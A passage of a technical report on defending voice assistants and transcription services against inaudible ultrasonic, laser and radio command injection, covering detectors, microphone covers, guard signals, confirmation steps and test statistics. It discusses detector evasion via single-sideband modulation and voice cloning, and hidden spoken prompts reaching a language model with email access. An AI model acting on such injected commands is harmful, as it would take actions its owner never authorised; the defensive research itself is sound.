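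MicGuard appears to be the newest published detector of this kind. Defence papers from 2025 mostly take other approaches. *MetaGuardian*, for example, puts a structured material into the device's casing to block the attack before it reaches the microphone. In their 2025 tabletop study, Liu and colleagues criticise passive detectors, such as MicGuard and the classifier by Zhang and colleagues, because the assistant may already have carried out a command by the time the alarm sounds. This is a problem for an assistant that acts immediately, but a transcription service can avoid it by holding back the text until the check has finished. MicGuard's check took an average of 231 milliseconds on a Huawei P40 phone.

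### Two tones and two kinds of modulation

Xia and colleagues argue that detectors based on the squared term fail against single-sideband commands, including their own near-ultrasonic ones. They recorded "Hey Siri" from a person, a double-sideband ultrasonic attack and their single-sideband attack. Only the double-sideband attack's spectrogram had extra energy below 50 Hz and extra harmonics. They explain that the single-sideband signal leaves distortion of $\tfrac12(v^2+\hat v^2)$, where $v$ is the speech signal and $\hat v$ is its Hilbert transform, and that $\hat v^2$ cancels energy in $v^2$.

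A calculation with two tones shows that this is only half right. Let the speech be $v = \cos a + \cos b$, where $a$ and $b$ stand for the two tones' frequencies multiplied by $2\pi t$. Its Hilbert transform is $\hat v = \sin a + \sin b$. With two sidebands, the distortion is

$$\tfrac12v^2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cos 2a + \tfrac14\cos 2b + \tfrac12\cos(a+b) + \tfrac12\cos(a-b)$$

For a single sideband, the corresponding calculation gives

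$$\tfrac12(v^2+\hat v^2) = 1 + \cos(a-b)$$

Only the difference tone remains, as in the earlier example with 500 and 700 Hz, but it is twice as strong as with two sidebands. For speech tones at 500 and 530 Hz, each recovered with a strength of 1, the distortion is as follows.

| Frequency | Source | Strength with two sidebands | Strength with one sideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Hz | difference | ½ | 1 |
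| 1,000 Hz | first tone doubled | ¼ | none |
| 1,030 Hz | sum | ½ | none |
| 1,060 Hz | second tone doubled | ¼ | none |

The difference tone can't cancel because the signal in the air contains pairs of tones that produce it. On a 16 kHz carrier, the single sideband contains tones at 16.5 and 16.53 kHz, which are 30 Hz apart. The double-sideband signal has such a pair on each side of the carrier, but its tones are half as strong. Each pair therefore produces a 30 Hz tone a quarter as strong as the single-sideband pair does, and the two pairs together produce one half as strong.

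The same is true of speech in general, because $v^2+\hat v^2$ is the square of the voice's envelope, the $E$ in the earlier formula. The slow signal is $\tfrac14E^2$ with two sidebands and $\tfrac12E^2$ with one, so at the same level of recovered speech, a single-sideband command should leave a slow signal 6 dB stronger.

Xia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion partly because they compared $\tfrac12(v^2+\hat v^2)$ with $v^2$. Their own formula for double-sideband attacks gives $\tfrac12v^2$ for the same recovered speech. With that correction, the two-tone example has 60% more distortion energy with one sideband than with two, excluding the constant term.

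The objection is stronger for the harmonics. Single-sideband modulation removes the doubled frequencies and the sums, which probably account for part of the change that Zhang and colleagues saw between 500 and 1,000 Hz. Some distortion remains in that range, since speech components at 300 and 1,000 Hz still produce a difference tone at 700 Hz, but a classifier trained on double-sideband attacks may not recognise the new pattern.

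The skew of the waveform should also change. For a steady tone, the single-sideband distortion is a constant, which a capacitor removes, so there is no skew. A real voice comes in pulses as the vocal cords open and close, and its envelope rises and falls with them, so some skew should remain, though the amount has to be measured.

### Why the slow signal was missing

The algebra doesn't explain the spectrogram in which Xia and colleagues found no energy below 50 Hz. The single-sideband signal may have had shallower modulation, which weakens the distortion more than the speech, so the trace could disappear while the words stayed clear. A high-pass filter in the recorder, which removes low frequencies, would have the same effect if only one of the two attack recordings passed through it. The slow signal could also have been too faint to show on the spectrogram's colour scale.

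Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege*, played tones at 800 and 1,000 Hz to a Huawei P10 phone. They use its recording to illustrate that nonlinearity adds tones at the sum of the two frequencies, at their difference (here 200 Hz) and at twice each one. The test used audible tones, and the loudspeaker may have added some of the distortion, but the result still gives some independent support for the step that matters here, in which two neighbouring tones produce a third at their difference.

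No independent group appears to have measured the energy below 50 Hz in single-sideband commands. None of the detectors has a published result on such commands either.

| Detector | Carriers in the ultrasonic tests | Modulation | Expected effect of a single sideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' classifier | 25 kHz | double-sideband | weaker harmonic trace |
| LipRead | mainly 40 kHz | double-sideband | stronger slow signal, less skew |
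| Void | 21 kHz | amplitude modulation, sidebands not specified | unknown |
| NormDetect | no breakdown in the headline results | no breakdown in the headline results | unknown |
| MicGuard | 25, 32 and 40 kHz | double-sideband | unknown |

Xia and colleagues list the first three defences, along with SurfingAttack's, as open to evasion. Their case against the detectors that use the squared term rests on algebra and the spectrograms of one phrase, and they report no scores from running those detectors. For Void, they argue instead that a good loudspeaker with an even frequency response can defeat it. The Genelec result gives this some support, although Void still caught four out of five of those recordings.

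A fair test would modulate the same recorded phrases onto a carrier both ways, adjust them so the recovered speech is equally strong, and play them to the same microphone. The tester would then measure the energy below 50 Hz before any filter removes it and run the detectors on both sets. Until someone does this, operators should treat single-sideband attacks as untested.

### What happens to energy below 50 Hz

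Many speech systems filter out low frequencies because they contain rumble and handling noise but no words. Much of the slow signal also lies below 20 Hz, the lower limit of the microphones' rated range. Roy and colleagues could still detect it on a Samsung S6, but a microphone whose response falls more steeply at low frequencies might lose it before the audio is digitized.

Codecs and call software then impose limits of their own.

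| Audio path | Lowest frequency it normally keeps |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed WAV | set by the microphone and recording software |
| Traditional telephone call | about 300 Hz |
| AMR wideband | about 50 Hz |
| Opus reference encoder, voice setting | filter cutoff between 60 and 100 Hz |
| Opus reference encoder, general audio setting | about 3 Hz |

A telephone recording is therefore useless for finding the slow signal. Whether an internet call preserves it depends on a setting that the transcription service can't see. Converting a file to 16 kHz sampling doesn't harm the low frequencies, but the software may apply a high-pass filter in the same step.

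Evidence of an attack can survive a gentle filter. A common second-order filter with a cutoff at 80 Hz weakens a 20 Hz signal and any room rumble at that frequency equally, by about 24 dB, so the timing of the slow signal can still match the voice. LipRead's correlation could survive this, but its power measurement would be too low by the same amount and would make an attack look harmless. If a codec then discards the weakened signal, or later electronic noise covers it, the correlation disappears too.

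The effect of noise suppression is harder to predict. Huang and colleagues mixed voices with several kinds of noise and recorded them on a Vivo Nex phone with built-in noise reduction. The phone strongly suppressed the simpler noises but left the one they built from speech sounds. A recovered command should therefore pass through such a suppressor easily. The slow signal varies with the speech, which might protect it from a suppressor that removes only steady sounds. But it has no harmonics and often lies in a band full of rumble, so a suppressor that processes each frequency band separately may remove it.

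Detectors that use the wider speech spectrum depend less on the lowest frequencies. Void, for example, flagged its 311 attacks after M4A compression. But noise suppression can leave gaps and short artificial tones in harmless speech, which a detector trained on untreated recordings might flag as abnormal. MicGuard was trained on LibriSpeech clips that began as MP3 audiobooks, so it may have learned not to flag ordinary compression, but it needs a separate test on calls with strong noise suppression.

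An in-band check is safest on the first digital copy of the audio, before suppression, high-pass filtering and compression. To find out what the later stages remove, an operator can add tones at 10, 20 and 40 Hz to the resampler test file and compare their strengths before and after each stage. If the tones disappear, a detector that uses the slow signal should report "band not available" for that route, as the high-band checks do.

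## Defences beyond the recorded spectrum

If the recorder has filtered out the high frequencies and a phone call has removed the lowest ones, a detector may have only a plausible sentence to examine. Some defences don't depend on the recording. They prevent the microphone from turning ultrasound into speech, compare the signals from several microphones, or limit what a spoken sentence can make a device do. Manufacturers mostly control changes to the microphone, but anyone who builds a voice service can restrict what its commands do.

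### Blocking ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier

A filter ahead of the amplifier would remove the carrier before it could produce speech in the amplifier. According to *MetaGuardian*, such a filter is hard to add to existing devices because the microphone and amplifier are usually sealed in one proprietary chip, circuits vary from device to device, and an external filter would need its own sensor and power supply. These obstacles don't apply to a company designing a new chip, but an electrical filter still could not stop any mixing that happens in the microphone's membrane.

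An acoustic filter can, because it weakens the ultrasound while it is still sound. The MetaGuardian cover is a small piece of 3D-printed resin that fits over the microphone opening. It contains tiny cavities that resonate at ultrasonic frequencies and absorb energy there. The resonant frequency of each is roughly

$$f_0 = \frac{c}{4(h+r)}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, $h$ is the depth of the cavity and $r$ is the radius of its neck. One cavity blocks a band only 1 or 2 kHz wide, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would normally take about 13. The researchers found that cavities placed 0.1 millimetres apart affect one another and block wider bands, which reduced the number to three, with depths of 2, 3.2 and 4.8 millimetres.

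In simulations, less than 15% of the sound between 16 and 40 kHz got through the cover. If that figure refers to pressure, the cover weakens the carrier by at least 16 dB and, because of the square law, the recovered command by about 33 dB.

The researchers tested the cover on nine phones and smart speakers, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. They sent commands on carriers at 18, 25 and 40 kHz, with 30 attempts for each attack. Every attempt failed at the longest distances reported for these attacks in earlier work, and more than 93% failed at half a metre.

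The result at half a metre is more informative than those at longer distances, which extended to 19.8 metres. The paper gives no success rate for the same equipment against uncovered devices, so some of the distant attacks might have failed even without a cover.

The cover had little effect on ordinary use in the tests. All the devices recognized commands such as "Play music" from 20 volunteers and a synthetic voice. The cover also contains a folded channel that strongly amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, to disrupt a different kind of attack hidden in audible sound. Those frequencies carry much of the detail in consonants. A device can recognize a short, familiar command without that detail, but may need it for names and unusual words, so the cover would need a harder test for use with a dictation service.

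The phone version measures 40 by 25 by 15 millimetres and clips onto the phone's bottom edge. The version for smart speakers covers one microphone, so a speaker with seven microphones needs seven. Either version may interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition.

### A less sensitive amplifier

The iPhone 6 Plus resisted hidden commands without a cover, probably because of a low-gain amplifier whose output stayed proportional to the sound up to 115 dB, compared with 73 dB for the iPhone X. Xia and colleagues also measured the drawback for the owner by playing "Hey Siri, turn down the volume" from a Pixel phone on the same desk at 40 dB, the level of a soft voice.

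| Distance | iPhone 6 Plus woke | iPhone 6 Plus carried out the command | iPhone X and XR did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 30 cm | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 cm | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 cm | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer phones also responded to a soft voice from more than 5 metres away. Xia and colleagues suspect that Apple moved to amplifiers with more gain because of poor performance with Siri.

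A designer might avoid some of this loss by keeping the analogue gain low and amplifying the signal after digitization, when multiplication adds no distortion. However, this would also amplify the converter's noise. If the whole 42 dB difference between the two phones came from gain, making it up digitally would lose about seven bits of the converter's resolution. A very quiet converter could give up some of those bits. No published study appears to have tested this method against hidden commands, and it would not correct any distortion in the membrane.

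### Comparing several microphones

Ultrasound reaches the sides of a device much less evenly than a voice does. At 500 Hz, a sound wave is about 69 centimetres long and bends easily around a smart speaker. At 25 kHz, it is 1.4 centimetres long, so the speaker blocks much of it and a microphone on the far side receives much less.

*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to detect attacks. The paper attributes the difference partly to air absorbing ultrasound faster than audible sound, but over the width of a smart speaker that amounts to a small fraction of a decibel, so the shadow must cause most of the difference.

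Each microphone demodulates the ultrasound that reaches it into the ordinary speech band. This demodulation follows a square law, so any difference in ultrasound level between microphones, measured in decibels, is doubled. A detector can measure the resulting difference without recording the carrier or using a high sampling rate, but it needs a separate recording from each microphone.

The program keeps only the sound between 50 Hz and 2 kHz, discards the pauses and cuts the rest into windows of 0.4 seconds. For each window it calculates three values:

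1. The difference in power between the strongest and weakest channels.
2. The standard deviation of the power across all channels.
3. The correlation between the spectra of the two channels that differ most in power.

A support vector machine then classifies the window. The program can also estimate where the attack came from by choosing the side with the strongest signal.

Zhang and colleagues built a cylinder the size of a smart speaker, with one microphone on top and four around the side, and a phone-sized block with three microphones. They collected 500 recordings of commands from 25 volunteers and added synthetic speech. They played both normally through a small Bluetooth loudspeaker, then on carriers at 25, 32 and 40 kHz through ultrasonic loudspeakers.

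| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cylinder, overall | about 99% accuracy |
| Direction of the attack, cylinder | 97.89% correct for one side, 100% for the other three |
| Phone-sized block, 90 cm away | above 96.8% accuracy |
| Obstacle between attacker and cylinder | at least 97.7% accuracy |
| Cylinder near two walls | at least 97.8% accuracy |
| Two attacking loudspeakers, equally far away on opposite sides | 91.1% accuracy, 85.7% of attacks detected |

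Attacking with two loudspeakers lowers the detection rate because each loudspeaker fills in the other's acoustic shadow. The loudspeakers need careful placement, but an attacker who can prepare the room could manage it.

All the ordinary commands came from a loudspeaker at least 30 centimetres away, so the tests did not cover people speaking close to a phone. A mouth 5 centimetres from the bottom microphone may be 15 centimetres from the top one, a difference in distance that alone makes the sound about 10 dB quieter at the top one. A finger or a badly fitting case over one microphone would also make the levels uneven. Even in the laboratory, one microphone less sensitive than the others caused a few extra false alarms. A manufacturer would have to include such cases in the training data.

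The researchers present EarArray as a method that needs no new hardware, since most phones already have several microphones. They list four for the iPhone XR and seven for the Amazon Echo. However, they had to build their own devices because the commercial ones didn't let them record all the channels separately. The Echo's microphones are also on its flat top, where the acoustic shadow should be weaker than around the side of the test cylinder.

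App developers face the same restriction, and a transcription service usually receives a single channel that the phone has already mixed. The comparison therefore has to run in the manufacturer's software. The manufacturer could send the result with the audio, in the same way as a "band not available" message.

### Signals that expose or spoil the attack

A device can also use its microphone's nonlinearity against the attacker. He, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Canceling Inaudible Voice Commands Against Voice Control Systems*, proposed adding a protective ultrasonic signal to the room. Later papers describe the method differently, and the EarArray paper alone gives two descriptions, an inverted copy of the attack and a "guard" signal that captures the attack and can neutralise it.

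The second description fits better with an early version by one of the co-authors, Qian, whose 2018 student report proposed playing steady tones at 23 and 43 kHz near the device. If an attack arrives on a 30 kHz carrier, the microphone mixes it with both tones and produces copies of the command around the difference frequencies, 7 and 13 kHz. These copies are below the filter's cutoff, so they appear in an ordinary recording. The program looks for two peaks whose frequencies add up to 20 kHz, shifts one copy down to the speech band and subtracts it from the recording.

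Comparing the high band with the speech fails when the recorder removes all ultrasound. The added tones move evidence from above the filter's cutoff to below it, so such a recorder can still preserve the evidence.

The rule about 20 kHz holds only for carriers between 23 and 43 kHz. A carrier at 21 kHz would produce peaks at 2 and 22 kHz, which add up to 24 kHz, and the filter might remove the upper peak. Near-ultrasonic carriers at 16 to 22 kHz are also outside the rule's range. Qian was still building the circuits for a real test.

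The finished system needs an ultrasonic transmitter beside the protected device. *MetaGuardian* lists it among hardware defences that stop more than 90% of attacks, and says it leaves the assistant's normal functions intact but is not portable. Xia and colleagues consider the system hard to evade.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the competing defence EarArray, object to the constant ultrasound. They cite research linking ultrasound to hearing loss, nausea and headaches, and add that it may drive away cats and dogs. Whether a guard signal could have these effects depends on its level, which they don't take into account. Its frequency also matters, since many young people can hear a tone at 18 kHz, while one above 40 kHz is inaudible to people.

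### A disturbance from the phone's own loudspeaker

Liu and colleagues describe a defence called SUAD in the same 2025 paper as their tabletop attack. It needs no extra transmitter because the phone's loudspeaker continuously plays a faint disturbance on an 18 kHz carrier. When a hidden command arrives, the two signals mix in the microphone, and the recogniser receives a garbled command.

The researchers used a speech recogniser to design the disturbance. They adjusted it repeatedly, keeping its strength below a fixed limit, until the recogniser got more than 70% of the characters wrong. An attack can start at any moment and use any carrier, so they varied both during training.

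The square law explains why such a weak signal can spoil an attack without harming ordinary speech. Let the attack be $a\,[1+v(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t)$, where $a$ sets its strength, and let the disturbance be $\delta(t)\cos(2\pi f_x t)$. The low-frequency part of the square is

$$\tfrac12a^2[1+v]^2 + \tfrac12\delta^2 + a\,[1+v]\,\delta\cos\bigl(2\pi(f_c-f_x)t\bigr)$$

The first term contains the hidden command and the other two interfere with it. All three are multiplied by the microphone's small error factor, $B$, so a weak disturbance can compete with the command. A person's voice passes through the microphone at full strength and easily drowns out the interference.

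Liu and colleagues tested the defence against their own attack as well as SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack from 50 centimetres. It stopped more than 98% of each attack's attempts to wake the assistant. They also played normal wake words 100 times during the attacks, and the disturbance did not stop the assistant from responding.

They attribute the protection to the mixing of the two carriers, the last term in the formula, but that cannot be the whole explanation. An attack at 21 kHz would place the interference around 3 kHz, among the speech frequencies, but one at 40 kHz would place it around 22 kHz, too high to disrupt the command. Protection should then get worse as the attacker's carrier frequency rises, but they found that it improved slightly. The $\tfrac12\delta^2$ term may contribute, since it doesn't depend on the attacker's carrier.

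A louder attack should also work better, because doubling the sound pressure makes the command four times as strong but the mixed interference only twice as strong, and leaves the $\tfrac12\delta^2$ term unchanged. The main tests were all at 50 centimetres, so they don't show how close an attacker must come to overpower the disturbance.

Some phones, including those running Siri and Google Assistant, mute their loudspeaker after the wake word. Unless the manufacturer exempts the disturbance from muting, it would stop once the owner has woken the assistant, just as the phone begins listening for a command.

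The 18 kHz disturbance would also set off a frequency check, because it is at the edge of the screened band. The phone can allow for the tone because it is playing it, but a laptop recording a meeting across the table can't. Teenagers in the room may also hear the tone.

The operating system has a simpler defence against attacks that use the phone's own loudspeaker. It can inspect the digital audio before playing it, when no microphone or room has altered it, and remove everything above about 15 kHz. Any phone would then be as poor a transmitter as the LG phone in Xia and colleagues' tests. The filter would also remove the highest treble from music and stop apps from exchanging data by near-ultrasound. It would not stop attacks from a television or an attacker's own loudspeaker.

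### Commands injected by light and radio

A device protected against ultrasound may still accept commands that never travel through the air as sound. In the MicGuard paper, Liu and colleagues tested two such attacks alongside ultrasound. An attacker can aim a laser at the microphone opening and vary the beam's brightness with the speech signal, which makes the membrane vibrate. Electromagnetic interference can induce the signal in the microphone's circuits, or in a charging cable that acts as an antenna.

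An energy check at 18 to 22 kHz would miss many of these attacks. One laser flashed at 16 or 32 kHz, and both rates left a spectral line at 16 kHz in recordings sampled at 48 kHz. Neither the laser whose brightness varied smoothly nor the electromagnetic attack left a line, so MicGuard has to catch those two with its second stage, described in the previous section. The whole detector's average AUC across all the attacks was 98%.

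MicGuard needs no added sensor, so it is the easiest defence in this section to install on existing devices. But like other software detectors, it depends on whatever evidence of an attack remains in the recording.

Physical defences can also help against lasers. The MetaGuardian cover is opaque, and a light sensor behind it detected nothing when the researchers shone a 60-milliwatt laser pointer at the cover from five angles. Zhang and colleagues expect EarArray to detect lasers because the beam reaches only one microphone. Neither team reports testing a laser that carried a spoken command. A cover over the microphone opening would do little against interference that enters through the charging cable.

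### Checking that a person is speaking

Another approach is to look for physical signs of a speaker. Several research systems use sensors other than the main microphone:

- Motion sensors in a phone or watch can pick up vibrations caused by the sound.
- A millimetre-wave radar can detect movement in the speaker's throat.
- A throat microphone can do the same by touch.
- A smart speaker can use inaudible sonar to locate a person and check that the command came from that direction.

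*MetaGuardian* puts the success rate of the radar and the throat microphone above 90%. Both are impractical for most people, since the radar needs a bulky, power-hungry sensor and the microphone has to be worn all day. Motion sensors are already in phones but not in most smart speakers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sonar can fail if an attacker is moving nearby, because it may mistake the attacker for the user.

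Like Void, such checks would also reject people who join a meeting by video call.

### Recognising the owner's voice

Speaker verification compares a voice with samples that the owner recorded during setup. It can reject a hidden command in the wrong voice, although it does not detect ultrasound. In the 2017 test of Siri described earlier, it failed to reject 39% of attempts using synthetic voices that did not imitate the owner's.

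Attackers can now imitate the owner's voice from very little speech. Liu and colleagues needed about five seconds of it for their tabletop attack. One model extracted the characteristics of the victim's voice, a second generated the command in that voice, and a third turned the result into sound, corrected for the tabletop. These commands woke the assistants on six phones in a median of at least 89.8% of attempts.

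This figure reflects more than speaker verification, since a failed attempt may have been too distorted to understand. The experiment also involved only five people's voices. But every successful attempt got past whatever voice check was active, so the checks on these phones can't have stopped many of the cloned voices. Newer software may stop more of them.

Xia and colleagues knew of no assistant that checked the speaker's voice again after the wake word. An attacker therefore needs the owner's voice for only two or three words and can use any voice for the rest. Checking the voice on every command would prevent this unless the attacker had a good clone of the owner's voice, but it would also reject more legitimate requests, because a cold, a noisy room or a distant microphone changes how a voice sounds.

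Speaker verification is still useful against an attack aimed at many people at once, because a video with one hidden soundtrack can't contain a clone of every viewer's voice. It may also reduce the distance from which an attack works. But a voice match should not be enough to authorise an action that could harm the owner.

### Asking for confirmation

A confirmation step works only if an attacker can't complete it with hidden sound. A spoken "yes" adds little protection, because the attacker can include one in the soundtrack after a suitable pause.

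| Safeguard | How a hidden command could pass | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Voice check on the wake word | a clone says the wake word, any voice says the rest | occasional failed attempts |
| Spoken "yes" | the soundtrack includes the answer | a few seconds |
| Secret spoken code | the attacker has overheard the code | saying a secret aloud |
| Repeating random digits | live equipment hears the digits and answers | slow, and annoying if frequent |
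| Fingerprint, face or PIN on the device | not by sound alone | hands or eyes must be free |
| Approval on a second device | not by sound alone | the device must be within reach |

Requiring the user to repeat random digits blocks audio prepared in advance, because the attacker can't know which digits will be chosen. An attacker with a microphone in the room and a program that can generate the answer can still get through. Sound can't imitate a touch or a face scan, so these are better checks for opening a lock, sending money or reading private messages.

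Checking that a phone is already unlocked is a weaker defence than requiring its owner to unlock it. In Liu and colleagues' scenario, the victim leaves an active phone on a table and speaks to it from time to time, so a hidden command would pass a check that the phone is unlocked. For each sensitive action, the device should ask for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN at the time of the request.

Confirmation prompts are hardest on people who use voice control because they can't easily touch a screen, such as drivers and people with limited movement. Asking them to confirm every request would make the assistant useless to them. A service can keep the burden small by asking only when an action is hard to undo or exposes private information, and by accepting approval on a watch or another trusted device.

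Some commands look harmless but make a later attack easier. Turning down the volume hides the assistant's replies, and turning on airplane mode cuts the phone off from calls and warnings. Xia and colleagues' attack delivered both kinds of command. A product team that sorts commands by risk should therefore consider what each one lets an attacker do next.

### Replies that the owner can notice

Spoken replies do not reliably alert the owner to an attack, because the attacker can often silence them with a first command. The owner may also be asleep or out of the room.

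A manufacturer could set a minimum volume for replies about sensitive actions and refuse spoken requests to go below it, though the assistant would then be noisier at night. A message sent to the owner's other devices is harder to silence by voice and leaves a record, but the owner may not read it for hours.

The timing of a spoken confirmation matters more than its volume. If the assistant says "The door is open", the owner learns of the attack only after it has succeeded. If the assistant announces the action first and waits, somebody in the room can cancel it. Nobody will do so in an empty room, so the assistant should not go ahead if it gets no reply.

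### Rules for transcripts and voice agents

Even if a service only produces text, a program that reads the text might act on a hidden command, for example by unlocking a door. If a meeting transcript goes to a language model with access to email, the model could treat a hidden sentence as an instruction to send an email. Ling and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that long hidden prompts can reach such models with few errors.

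The safest rule is never to treat words in a recording as authorisation. The model may summarise a meeting in which somebody says "send the contract", but it may send the contract only if the user requests it through another channel. This is less convenient, because the program can no longer act on tasks that people assign aloud in the meeting, though it can list them for the user to approve.

A rule against acting on speech would defeat the purpose of a voice agent, but its developer can limit the agent's actions instead. The software that sends a payment should check the amount, the recipient and the required approval, regardless of how the model interpreted the speech. Checking only the transcript isn't enough, because the transcript may not match what a live voice model interpreted from the audio.

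Ordinary program code should also write the confirmation message, using the actual recipient and amount. If the language model writes it, a hidden prompt might influence the description as well as the action, and the owner could approve something different from what the screen shows.

Permission rules are easier to test than acoustic defences because the tests require no ultrasound. The assistant treats a recovered command as speech, so a tester can say the command aloud. The tester should try each sensitive action with the device locked, unlocked and at its lowest volume, first in the owner's voice and then in somebody else's. The tester should also repeat the tests after software updates, which can change the rules.

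## Testing a detector and choosing its threshold

A test of a screening program has to measure two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the program flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it passes. Both depend heavily on the recordings in the test. The easiest "attack" to produce is a file in which software has shifted speech to higher frequencies, but testing with such files gives the wrong miss rate for commands that arrive through a microphone.

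### Why a shifted file is the wrong test

A shifted file has strong energy above 18 kHz and no command in the speech band. The iPhone 14 Pro recordings by Ling and colleagues had a command in the speech band but no strong energy above 18 kHz. A detector could therefore flag every shifted file and still miss every recording like theirs.

PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, makes shifted files. According to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_converter.audio_frequency_converter*, in the version online in February 2026, the converter multiplies the speech $v(t)$ by a 20 kHz wave and saves the result at the file's original sampling rate:

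$$y(t) = v(t)\cos(2\pi\cdot 20{,}000\,t)$$

The multiplication produces two copies of the speech rather than a single shifted one. A 1 kHz tone becomes a pair at 19 and 21 kHz, each half as strong as the original. The lower copy of speech at 6 kHz lands at 14 kHz, where many adults can hear it. If a faulty resampler then converts the file to a 16 kHz sample rate, the 1 kHz tone appears at 3 and 5 kHz.

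The file also lacks a carrier, so a microphone would record each tone at twice its original frequency and lose the words. Playing the file aloud therefore doesn't test a carrier attack.

The converter produces audible garble instead of ultrasound when the input file has a low sampling rate. Synthetic speech often comes at 16 or 24 kHz, and neither rate can represent a 20 kHz wave. At both rates the wave folds down to 4 kHz, leaving nothing above 18 kHz. Microsoft's *Audio Converters* demonstrates the converter on a file from a text-to-speech service without giving its sampling rate. Anyone who follows the example should check the rate before concluding that a screen missed an ultrasonic input.

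Passing the test with a 44.1 or 48 kHz file means that the screen runs before the pipeline discards the high band and that its threshold is low enough to detect a strong signal. The file is a good routine check after software updates because it will expose a change that puts the screen after the resampler. It also tests how a service handles such uploads. It does not measure the miss rate for recorded attacks. It also does not show that a language model resists hidden commands, because after proper resampling the model receives something close to silence.

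### What to record

A sound test needs:

- attacks recorded over the air on the devices people will use, saved at the point in the pipeline where the screen runs
- several recorder models, with at least two units of the most common ones
- carriers above 20 kHz and carriers between 16 and 22 kHz, with one sideband and with two
- devices, rooms and voices that nobody used to train the detector or set its threshold
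- harmless near-ultrasound, such as a beacon or a public-address tone, both alone and while somebody speaks an ordinary command
- ordinary speech in noise, close to the microphone and from a loudspeaker
- attacks by people who know how the detector works and have tried to get past it

An operator without the test equipment can send devices to an acoustics laboratory. The hidden and ordinary versions of each command should use the same phrases and voices, at similar distances. Otherwise the detector may be responding to a difference in voice, loudspeaker or room.

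Only attacks that deliver their command should count towards the miss rate, because a garbled command does no harm whether or not the detector flags it. In the MicGuard study, Liu and colleagues rightly discarded attack samples that had come through incorrectly. The most useful attack recordings are those that barely work, because they leave the weakest traces.

Varying the distance and recorder model is a better use of testing time than varying the direction. Xia and colleagues tried 25 combinations of angles between a phone's loudspeaker and a target 25 centimetres away. The wake word worked every time, and the command worked at least 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues likewise found no clear relation between an attack's angle and MicGuard's miss rate.

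Background noise in the test should include speech. Liu and colleagues played white noise and speech at levels up to 70 dB, and speech lowered MicGuard's scores more than white noise did. They attribute part of the drop to false alarms, since noise makes a harmless recording look disordered. Chinese commands also lowered the scores slightly, perhaps because the training speech was all English. A service with users in several languages should test the detector in each language.

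MicGuard is a good model for the fourth item on the list, since none of its training data came from the devices in the test. The study is weaker on the last item. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker with full knowledge of the system would fail because injected signals always leave disorder behind, but they did not test such an attack. Xia and colleagues also offer an argument instead of a test. Roy and colleagues did test altered attacks on LipRead, though they designed both the attacks and the detector. People who didn't build the detector should do this part of the test, with access to its description and scores, and they should report whether they succeeded and how long they spent.

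### Recordings that already exist

Public data can cover only part of this list. The largest shared set of attacks found so far is a sample of the DolphinAttack recordings. The project's description lists more than 2,900 recordings of over 20 commands, at seven distances and by five speakers, but not the sample's recording devices, carrier frequencies or sampling rates. The project concerns double-sideband attacks above 20 kHz, so a tester will need other recordings for near-ultrasonic and single-sideband commands.

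Ling and colleagues published example audio and stored results with their 2026 paper, but withheld the code that generates the near-ultrasonic signals. This reasonable compromise for safety lets others check the reported numbers, but not make matching attacks for a new recorder.

The SoniControl project offers a downloadable set of ultrasonic signals from mobile apps, including some based on Google Nearby, that can serve as harmless test sounds. The team also made lower-pitched versions that people can hear, but these are unsuitable for testing. Playing the original signals to the recorder is better than adding them to a speech file in software, because the recorder may filter or distort them.

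A better shared dataset could resemble *ReMASC*, a collection of genuine and replayed voice commands recorded in various environments by four systems, each with a different microphone array. *ReMASC* covers ordinary replay, so it can supply harmless speech and loudspeaker playback but no ultrasonic attacks.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a detector has a true error rate $p$. The chance that it makes no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

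$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the upper 95% confidence limit. The approximation, dividing three by the number of trials, works well above about 30 trials.

| Harmless recordings tested | Limit if none set off an alarm | Limit if one did | False alarms a day at 20 commands, if none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | up to 2.8 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | up to 1.2 |
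| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | up to 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | up to 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | up to 0.06 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | up to 0.02 |

The 3% limit on false alarms applies to the detector by Xia and colleagues. At that rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would get about four false alarms a week. The detector caught all 200 attacks in the test, but its miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A test would need about 1,800 harmless commands without a false alarm to support a claim that the same user would get at most one a month.

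Small tests give much weaker evidence. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues classified seven out of seven attacks correctly. The usual two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the lower limit on the detection rate is the $q$ for which $q^7 = 0.025$, or 59%. This convention is slightly stricter than the one in the table. For 100 perfect trials, it puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3.6% instead of 3.0%. Either convention is acceptable if the tester states which one was used.

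The same arithmetic applies to defences that block attacks. Liu and colleagues report that SUAD's protective disturbance stopped more than 98% of attacks at each carrier frequency in their tabletop study, with 100 attempts per frequency. If 99 of 100 attacks failed, the true blocking rate could be as low as about 95%. The slight improvement they saw at higher frequencies could easily be due to chance.

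All these limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. One person saying one wake word 100 times at 5 centimetres gives a fair estimate for that person, phrase and distance, but a poor one for other people. Large tests have this problem too. Li and colleagues evaluated NormDetect on 383,320 samples, but these came from 24 devices. If the risk is that some microphone behaves unusually, the relevant sample size is 24. Even if the detector worked well on all 24 devices and they were chosen at random, it could still work poorly on up to 12% of device models.

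### Reading published scores

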